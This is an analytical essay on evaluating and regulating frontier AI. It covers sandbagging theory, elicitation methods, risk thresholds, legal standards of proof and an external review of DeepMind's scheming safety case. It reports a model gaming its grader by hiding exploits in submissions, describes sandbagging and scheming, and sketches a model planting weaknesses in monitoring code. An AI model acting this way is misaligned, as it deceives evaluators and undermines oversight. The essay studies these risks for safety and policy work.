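Mahran argues that better testers still couldn't catch every sandbagger if they relied only on the model's answers. His theory starts from the distinctions a system draws between its inputs. $P_A(s)$ is what an evaluator $A$ perceives when it sees input $s$. Two inputs $s$ and $s'$ look the same to $A$ when $P_A(s) = P_A(s')$. Mahran calls the division of all possible inputs into groups that look the same to $A$ a partition. A model is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can.

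In his example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions to a problem, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final digit from 0 to 9. A judge who looks only at the digit can sort them into ten groups. A model that also follows the reasoning can reply as if it saw only the digit, and the judge can't tell it from a model that is unable to follow the reasoning. But a model can't fake the ability to tell inputs apart. If it misreads 8 as 3, it has to treat the two alike, so it will get one of them wrong if the judge tries both.

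The general result is that a model $B$ can reproduce exactly the behaviour of any weaker model $C$ that draws no distinctions $B$ misses. The proof is short. Since $B$ sees everything that $C$ sees, there is a function $h$ that turns $B$'s perceptions into $C$'s, so that $P_C = h \circ P_B$. If $C$ turns its perceptions into replies by a rule $E_C$, then $B$ can use the rule $E_C \circ h$. Writing $\beta$ for a model's overall behaviour,

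$$\beta_B = E_C \circ h \circ P_B = E_C \circ P_C = \beta_C$$

The two models now give the same reply to every input, so even a cleverer evaluator with harder questions could not tell them apart. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model is cooperating.

That is close to saying that identical things look identical, and the assumptions matter more than the algebra. The theorem assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, not on earlier questions. It shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that a real model could compute it. $B$ would also have to know how $C$ behaves and copy that behavior. A real imitation would probably contain mistakes that a good evaluator could find, but the evaluator would still have to work out whether they came from concealment or from an unusual but honest model.

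So the developer needs something other than more test scores to defend the assumption that Mini is cooperating, although the theorem doesn't make it likely that Mini is hiding anything. Mahran's result covers only a fixed model that evaluators judge by its behaviour. It doesn't cover retraining the model or checking records that the model can't influence, such as a system log it has no permission to write to.

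### Abilities nobody thought to test for

Testers can look only for dangerous capabilities they have thought of. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine, and even flawless tests for all nine would not show whether a system has one that isn't on the list.

Some unexpected abilities turn up during tests of something else. METR's suite for GPT-5.6 Sol mainly measured software work, but the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade it. Other abilities don't look dangerous at first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra is much better than earlier models at multi-step reasoning puzzles when it isn't allowed to write the steps down. Most lists of threats wouldn't include this ability, but a model that needs to write less gives developers less of the written reasoning they partly rely on to catch misbehaviour.

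Mahran's theory also applies to evaluators, who can't discover from their own perceptions which differences they are missing. Only another observer that sees a difference can point it out, so adding an evaluator helps only if it can distinguish something the existing ones can't. If ten teams test Mini against the same list, they may measure the same few abilities very precisely. A bank's fraud investigator who has never worked in AI might add more than an eleventh team. Even then, the developer couldn't show that the list was complete.

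### What could narrow the gaps

Clymer and colleagues recommend the easiest improvement, which is to train the model on worked answers before testing it. This corrects much of the weakness of ordinary prompting, and in the auditing game it also undid the concealment. However, the worked answers have to come from the same kind of task, and the testers in the game ran out of time even though they had only five models to test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that some tasks have no worked answers. Other tasks have answers that nobody should write down. Extra training also doesn't fix poor proxy tasks or reveal an ability that nobody is testing for.

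Access to a model's internals helps mainly to uncover ability that the model is hiding. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it perform worse. When Tice and colleagues did this to models instructed to underperform, or sandbag, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark that they tried. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) disabled selected attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They chose the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when a model was sandbagging. On four models, this recovered more of the suppressed ability than disabling the same number of heads at random, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.

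Niyigaba and colleagues chose those heads, though, by comparing the model's internal activity under honest and sandbagging instructions. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether they have ever seen it behave honestly. In the auditing game, probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but an honest model's odd habits also triggered them, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. These methods can find evidence that an ability is present, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a probe may give the same reading for two internal states that differ in the way that matters.

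Predictions from earlier or smaller models help when tests are too easy, and they are the only one of these methods available before the new model exists. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small improvements on it were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It later measured the time horizon of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the earlier trend.

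Astra didn't fit the forecasts so well. Using data up to April 2026, the team that tested it without written reasoning had a median prediction that models could pass a 7-minute time horizon by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It now puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The pace of progress can also change. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at close to twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A developer that had extrapolated from the earlier period would have expected the following year's abilities to arrive much later than they did.

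A safety margin can partly compensate for underestimates of a model's abilities. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold in six months, so a company that tests twice a year should set its limit at no more than a third of the dangerous level. Measurement error requires a much larger margin. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 20 times its lowest, and a margin of that size would hold back many harmless models. No margin is large enough if a model can choose its own score, and nobody can set a margin for an ability that isn't being measured.

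Mini looks fairly safe by these standards. If its developer trained it on worked examples of flaw-finding and it still found only 3 or 4 of the 100 flaws, its score would stay below a dangerous level even with a generous margin added. The same evidence would be much less convincing for a large model that scored 3 or 4 but did very well on other programming tasks.

A larger auditing game would show how far regulators could trust such results. It would need dozens of models from several developers, with abilities hidden in different ways, including by accident, and the testers would have to be free to train the models. If the testers could accurately estimate each model's full ability, including on tasks that nobody can demonstrate, inability arguments about known dangers would deserve considerable trust. If they repeatedly failed, a regulator would have good reason to refuse such arguments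 for any model capable of sandbagging. For biology, the obvious experiment is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and several times as many participants, who should also be better trained.

For now, developers could take the simpler step of publishing, before each release, the highest score they expect anyone to get out of the model on each dangerous task in the following year. Regulators could then compare those predictions with what users achieve. After a few years, regulators would have a record of how often claims that a model couldn't do something had held up. The record would also include some of the abilities that nobody had listed, but only after somebody had found them.

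## How sure a regulator should be, and how much testing that takes

A regulator that approves a model because it passed its tests has to accept some chance of a mistake, since the tests may have missed something. The acceptable chance depends on how much harm would come from approving an unsafe model and how much would come from rejecting a safe one.

### The break-even probability

If a dangerous model gets out, it causes harm worth $H$. If the regulator holds a model back, people lose benefits worth $D$. When the probability that the model is dangerous is $p$, release costs $p \times H$ on average and delay costs $D$. A regulator that simply wants the smaller average loss should allow release when

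$$p < \frac{D}{H}$$

If delay would cost $1 billion and the harm would be a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.1%. In the Model 2 example, one possible limit on the chance of a $2 billion bank theft was 2 in 100 a year. By the same reasoning, that limit makes sense if a year without Model 2 would cost about $40 million.

The inequality assumes that delay prevents all of the harm. If criminals could do half of it anyway with a rival's model, the break-even probability doubles to 0.2%. The inequality also treats a loss of $1 trillion as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than a thousand times as much to avoid the larger loss, so they would want a lower break-even probability. Nobody knows either cost precisely. If the estimate of the harm could be ten times too high or too low, the break-even probability could be anywhere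 from 0.01% to 1%. The calculation still shows a regulator what it must believe about the costs to justify demanding 99.9% certainty or settling for 90%.

A developer can meet a regulator's demand for confidence and still exceed its limit on probability. Analysts put Model 2's yearly risk at 1.5 in 100 and were 80% confident that it was under 2 in 100. Both figures would fit an 80% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 and a 20% chance that it is 3.5 in 100. If the worse possibility were 10 in 100 instead, the analysts would still be 80% confident, but the average risk would be 2.8 in 100, which is over the limit. So the regulator also needs to ask how high the risk would be if the developer were wrong.

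### What a clean test is worth

In the fake-escape example, an agent with a 10% chance of being dangerous came down to about 2% by passing a test that a dangerous agent would see through one time in five. The same arithmetic applies to a new model that might help someone start a pandemic, if testers find nothing with a test that catches the ability 80% of the time. It assumes, though, that the test never flags a harmless model. To allow for false alarms, let $\pi$ be the probability before the test, $s$ the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and $f$ the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result is

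$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With $\pi$ at 10%, $s$ at 80% and no false alarms ($f = 0$), this comes to about 2.2%, which is 22 times the break-even figure of 0.1%. A single test would have to catch about 99.1% of dangerous models to bring it down to 0.1%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result on a test that catches 80% | Share a test must catch to leave 0.1% |
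|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 99.9% |

The regulator could reasonably start near the top row for Mini, the small version of Model 2, because many models of about that size are already in use. A model larger than any before it has no such record, so the developer and the regulator might start from different rows. They could then agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

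False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the 80% test also flagged half of all harmless models, a model that passed would have a 4.3% chance of being dangerous instead of 2.2%. Testers can usually catch more of the dangerous models by flagging models on weaker evidence, but they then flag more harmless ones too, as the testers did in the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

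Several weaker tests could in principle replace one excellent test, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If three such tests each catch 80% of dangerous models, all three would miss only 0.8% of them, leaving a risk of about 0.09%. But if one dangerous model in 20 could recognise when it was being tested and so pass every test, no number of extra tests would bring the risk below about 0.55%. A regulator therefore gains more from a different kind of test, such as further training on worked examples, than from another set of questions.

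### Failures too rare to see

So far the danger has been an ability that a model either has or lacks. Other dangers are rare failures. Model 2 might break into a system it has no permission to enter once in every 50,000 tasks. Testers who gave it 10,000 tasks would probably never see this happen.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible is the one for which this chance is only 5%:

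$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher than $3/n$, more than 95% of such test runs would produce at least one failure.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million clean trials. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, it would need about 460 million. A single failure in the original 10,000 trials would raise the upper limit for 100 million uses from 30,000 failures to about 47,000.

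A regulator might prefer to ask how likely the next stretch of use is to go well. If it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 10,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is about 50%. The chance that the next 100 million will all be clean is about 1 in 10,000. The regulator can therefore infer a fair amount from a clean record about a period of use as long as the test, but very little about one ten thousand times as long.

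Engineers met this problem when they began to use software to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate trigger was a requirement that some critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 340 years.

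In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish such low failure rates. They also examined two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these still needed too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version could catch another's mistakes. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and failures were independent, two would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and confirming that the versions rarely fail together would take as much testing as confirming that a single program rarely fails. The same objection applies to having one AI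 model check another when both learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar view the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noting that developers of software for the most critical roles usually did not rigorously demonstrate that it met its numerical targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood wrote that the reliability anyone could claim with scientific justification was "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

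AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993 because they can run many copies of a system at once. A million copies would finish 3 billion hours in about four months. But even at $1 an hour, the computing would cost $3 billion, and the developer would have to start again after any substantial update. The copies would also need realistic work to do, and the developer would need a way to detect their failures. If an automatic checker misses one failure in five, the developer needs 25% more trials for the same assurance.

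### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures wastes information, because a test that nearly went wrong counts the same as one that was never close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, uses the near misses. It looks at the elicitation probability of each test question, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that question, and studies how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows.

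Here is a simplified and invented version. Among 100 questions, the riskiest has a 1 in a million chance of producing a working attack. Among 1,000 questions, the riskiest has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and among 10,000 it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. No attack has appeared in testing. But if the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10 million questions would produce an attack one time in ten, so the developer would have reason to expect trouble soon after a wide release. (Jones and colleagues fit an extreme-value distribution, a curve that statisticians also use to estimate how high the worst flood in a century will be.)

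This could save an enormous number of trials, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the range the testers observed and that their questions resemble the ones users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing questions from past use or a small trial release. They would also keep forecasting after release, when the developer can use real questions to check whether the curve still fits and to estimate how much longer it can run the model at low risk. Such a forecast seems most useful for a new version of a popular product, and least useful for a model whose new abilities will attract new kinds of users.

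### Attackers keep what works

The rule of three depends on each use being a random draw from the same pool as the tests. Ordinary use comes reasonably close to this, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, then reuses any he finds and shares them with others.

Suppose Model 2's filter lets through one in 10,000 randomly worded requests for help with a break-in. A thief who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who makes 30,000 has a 95% chance. Once he finds wording that works, the filter may fail almost every time he, or anyone he shares it with, uses that wording. One discovery can then lead to thousands of failures, but the calculation assumed that each failure was independent of the others.

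Limiting attempts can help more than improving the filter. If the developer closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, the thief's chance of success falls to about 1% per account, and he needs a steady supply of new accounts. This protection is lost if he gets his own copy of the model.

For deliberate misuse, counting teams of attackers makes more sense than counting requests. Suppose the developer hires ten skilled teams, gives each a month, and none gets past the safeguards. The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that the next equally good team succeeds. If ten gangs with the same skill and time tried, the chance that at least one would get in could be as high as 95%. To bring the upper limit for a single gang under 5%, the developer would need 59 teams to try and fail. The world may not have 59 teams with the right skills, particularly in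 biology, and government hackers would be better than most of them.

Some safeguards need much less testing because they can fail fairly often and still meet the regulator's limit. The safeguards on Model 2 have to stop at least two in three break-ins to cut the yearly risk from 6 in 100 to the limit of 2 in 100. If testers make 100 realistic attempts and the safeguards stop 75, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above two in three. Under the stricter limit of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards must stop 59 in 60, and the same confidence would require about 180 attempts with none getting through. Both figures hold only if the testers attack as well as real thieves would.

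### Limits in other industries

One catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear limits cover different stages of an accident. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American operators must keep the yearly risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the American limit for core damage.

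Engineers calculate the risk of core damage from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, because measuring it by observation would take too long. By the rule of three, showing that a design meets the American limit would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which a fleet of 90 reactors would need more than 300 years to accumulate. Software has no parts that wear out, so aircraft certifiers rely largely on controls over how programmers write and review the code. Those controls are hard to apply to a neural network, because its behaviour isn't written in code that a reviewer could read.

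A regulator would also do better to limit the total risk per year than the risk per use. A limit of one catastrophe in a billion uses sounds as strict as the one for aircraft, but it would allow an average of one catastrophe every ten days from a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day. Risk also adds up across nuclear reactors. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, 90 reactors could have a combined risk of core damage of nearly 1 in 100 a year.

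Campos and colleagues would express a limit on AI risk as probability times severity over a period of time. Where nobody can quantify severity, they would accept a described event with a probability attached, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Their example illustrates the format, but it is a very loose limit. If such damage cost $10 billion, the regulator would be accepting an expected loss of up to $1 billion a year.

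They then connect the limit to things that a developer can measure. One number describes how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and another describes how well the safeguards work. Once the regulator has set the limit, the first number determines what the second has to be. If risk without safeguards is $R$ and the limit is $T$, the safeguards have to stop a share of at least

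$$1 - \frac{T}{R}$$

For Model 2 that is 1 − 2/6, or two thirds. If Model 3's scores implied a risk of 20 in 100, its safeguards would have to stop 90%. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to turn scores into risks. The experts could be asked, for example, which tasks a model would have to pass before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. If the safeguards fall short, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until better ones are in place. They add that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice developers can mainly adjust how capable the model is.

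Such an estimate is only as good as the experts' guesses. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits a numerical limit best, because companies already report many attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks on poorly defended systems should show up before large ones on well-defended systems. For loss of control, they find it hard to estimate even how severe the harm would be. Where the margins of error are too large, they suggest that analysts work through described scenarios instead. The regulator then no longer states exactly how sure it is, which is more honest than giving a precise number that nobody believes.

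### Assurance, care and reasonable practicability

British regulators don't use a fixed number for much of what they oversee. Under the "reasonably practicable" standard, as the Court of Appeal read it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer can stop reducing a risk only when the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In a criminal case under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. Behrens and Özcan describe the nuclear version, in which each operator submits a safety case and the regulator judges it individually, so two sites may end up with different levels of risk.

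American courts use a related test for negligence. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. This is the break-even inequality applied to precautions instead of release.

The two tests can give different answers. Model 2's remaining risk amounts to $30 million a year in expected losses. Suppose a new monitoring system costing $20 million a year would halve that, saving $15 million. Hand's formula wouldn't require the developer to buy it, but the British test probably would, because $20 million isn't grossly out of proportion to $15 million. If the system cost $300 million a year, neither test would require it.

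California's legislature considered several standards of proof while debating SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The first version, from February 2024, let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A later version required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care".

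Changing "assurance" to "care" shifted the standard from the model to the developer's conduct. A developer that had done every test anyone could think of might still lack assurance about its model. Under the care standard, it could release the model even if serious doubt remained, as long as it had tested as thoroughly as a sensible company would. Wiener argued for reasonable care because courts have long experience with it, but they have mostly applied it after an accident, when they know what went wrong. The August amendments also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened, which made the bill less like a requirement of proof and more like a liability law.

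In 2025 California tried again with SB 53. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill after, it said, carefully considering the lessons of SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but sets no standard of proof that a model must meet before release.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule out the danger

Companies have meanwhile adopted their own rule, which requires much less certainty. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests hadn't settled whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The company had been able to rule this out for earlier models. Because it couldn't for Opus 4, it released the model with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models that could give such help.

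OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, would reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by the 18th the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned training run. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Because it acted while still unsure, the company had stronger controls in place more than three weeks before it confirmed the danger.

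The rule allows the developer to release the model but requires safeguards unless the developer shows that the model doesn't need them. The same break-even reasoning shows why a low standard suits that question. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and prevent three quarters of a $1 trillion harm. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 15,000. Suppose also that holding the model back costs $1 billion. Because safeguards would already prevent most of the harm, holding the model back is better than releasing it with safeguards only if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 260. Between those two thresholds, the regulator should want the model released with safeguards.

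The rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because a developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards has to show that it doesn't need them. According to eWeek, OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored work needs. OpenAI applies the same principle to individual alerts. If its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that set it off.

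But no danger can be ruled out with certainty. The companies must have some probability in mind below which they treat a danger as ruled out, and neither has published one for these decisions. A company under commercial pressure could therefore rule out a danger that a more cautious one would not. The rule also works only while there are stronger safeguards to apply. If a developer can't rule out a danger that its best safeguards wouldn't contain, it has to decide whether to release the system at all, which again means deciding whether a risk of, say, 0.1% is acceptable.

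A regulator could adopt the rule by setting a threshold, such as requiring the highest safeguards for any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a given ability, and could let outside experts estimate that chance. By the earlier formula, a developer starting from a 10% chance would need tests that catch about 99.9% of dangerous models to avoid the requirement. Almost no developer could show that for a large model, so in practice those safeguards would be the default.

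### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 would put the burden of proof on the government, rather than the developer, in decisions to block a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on Politico's report, the government could block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud, however large.

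Under the draft bill described in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

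Model 2 shows how high this standard is. A $2 billion bank theft is a large enough harm, and a cyberattack is one of the listed causes. But a theft with a 1.5% chance of happening each year is hardly imminent, so Commerce probably couldn't block Model 2 even if its developer had no evidence that the safeguards worked. A model with a 2.2% chance of helping to cause a pandemic would be a harder case. A judge might call that chance a foreseeable risk, but Commerce would still have to show that it was imminent, and before release there may be no identified terrorist.

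If the judge required Commerce to prove that the model was more likely than not to cause the harm, the threshold would be 50%. By the break-even formula, that threshold makes sense only if blocking the model costs half as much as the catastrophe, or $500 billion for a $1 trillion pandemic.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework was less demanding. Under one of its options, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even after accounting for safeguards. The agency could also act if the developer hadn't completed the required assessments, or if the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. Under the October draft, as reported, missing evidence of this kind wouldn't be enough to block a model.

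Under the draft, outside evaluators would still examine each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce if they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds. But they wouldn't need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Commerce couldn't set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

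The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without first persuading a judge. The bill would also require evaluators to have licences. According to CNA, Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but still weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim is highly critical of the draft but credits it with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research.

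Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A regulator that can block a model on weak evidence can also block one for political reasons, and the developer would find that hard to prove. The break-even formula leaves out this risk. Someone who expects the government to misuse its power one time in ten should want it to need stronger evidence to block a model than someone who trusts it completely.

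The draft would also override some state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to get a court order than it is now. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). In November, the law firm Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on 19 November, would instead let states keep stricter rules of their own (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

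A law could set different standards of proof for a short hold and a long ban. Anthropic's June framework mentions temporary orders for imminent risks, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. A regulator could also use such orders for risks that are uncertain rather than imminent. If a year's delay costs $1 billion, a month costs roughly $80 million. If the possible harm is $1 trillion and another month of testing has an even chance of exposing it, the hold is worth its cost when the probability of that harm is above about 1 in 6,000. A permanent ban costs far more, so the law could reasonably require the government to prove far more to get one.

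## How published risk analyses have fared under outside review

Whatever standard of proof a law sets, someone has to check the developer's analysis against it. Since 2025, outside reviewers have closely examined several real analyses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended.

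### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the argument in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is an inability argument, like the one for Mini. If a developer can show that its model is too weak to scheme successfully, it doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

The case has two branches. In one, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need stealth (getting around oversight without anyone noticing) at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running. In the other branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If $H$ stands for severe harm, $S$ for sufficient stealth and $A$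 for sufficient awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

A model with excellent stealth could still pass, provided it had no idea of its situation.

DeepMind cited published research and its own threat modelling to show that severe harm takes both abilities. It then used proxy tasks to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short, and the model did poorly enough on them for DeepMind to call it "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. DeepMind also published the tests and listed several defeaters, which are doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

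### What six reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped to develop, under which a case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. Together they then worked out how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases against relying on the argument. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias.

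DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case. Another of its papers described such harm as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualified. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society agrees on a definition, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers. To continue the review, they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A $2 billion bank theft would meet that threshold, but it probably wouldn't "significantly harm humanity", as DeepMind's description requires.

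The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and filters. They drew up their own description of a likely deployment, with eleven components that included a memory store, a gateway to tools and the people who approve the results. DeepMind's tests examined only one of the eleven, the language model.

A system's other components can partly make up for abilities the model lacks. A model that starts with little awareness of its surroundings can gradually learn about them from its instructions, saved notes and tool results. It can also combine actions that each look harmless, so it needs less stealth than the tests assume. DeepMind's description of the setting as "internal deployment" left a similar gap, because it could have meant deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and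 controls Search, Android and Chrome.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To support its claim about stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight had prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled. DeepMind labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the assertion, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

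They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary checks failed to stop a mistake in a system with great reach, and the harm did not depend on anyone hiding anything.

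CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that a single change can do enormous damage, but not how often someone could deliberately get such a change past the checks. Still, DeepMind's premise was that humans under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and one example is enough to refute that. DeepMind could instead claim that humans rarely cause such harm, but then it could conclude only that severe harm is unlikely, and would have to estimate how unlikely.

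The reviewers also described a slower route to harm. If a company uses one model to help write the software that monitors its other models, that model could leave small weaknesses that a more capable successor exploits months later. The reviewers thought this had low to moderate plausibility, but that the plausibility was rising as companies gave models more of this work. They thought a similar outcome without any bad intent was highly plausible unless companies kept up strong oversight, since staff who rely on a model for more and more of their work may stop understanding the systems they are supposed to control.

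### Moderate evidence for narrow claims

To grade DeepMind's test results, two of the reviewers asked how much more likely the results $E$ would be if a claim $C$ were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

They thought any exact figure would be too subjective to publish, so they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The results gave moderate support to two narrow claims, that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that it didn't reliably show the particular kinds of aware behaviour those tasks measured. But the safety case depends on the broader claims that the model lacked these abilities in real use, and the results gave those only weak support.

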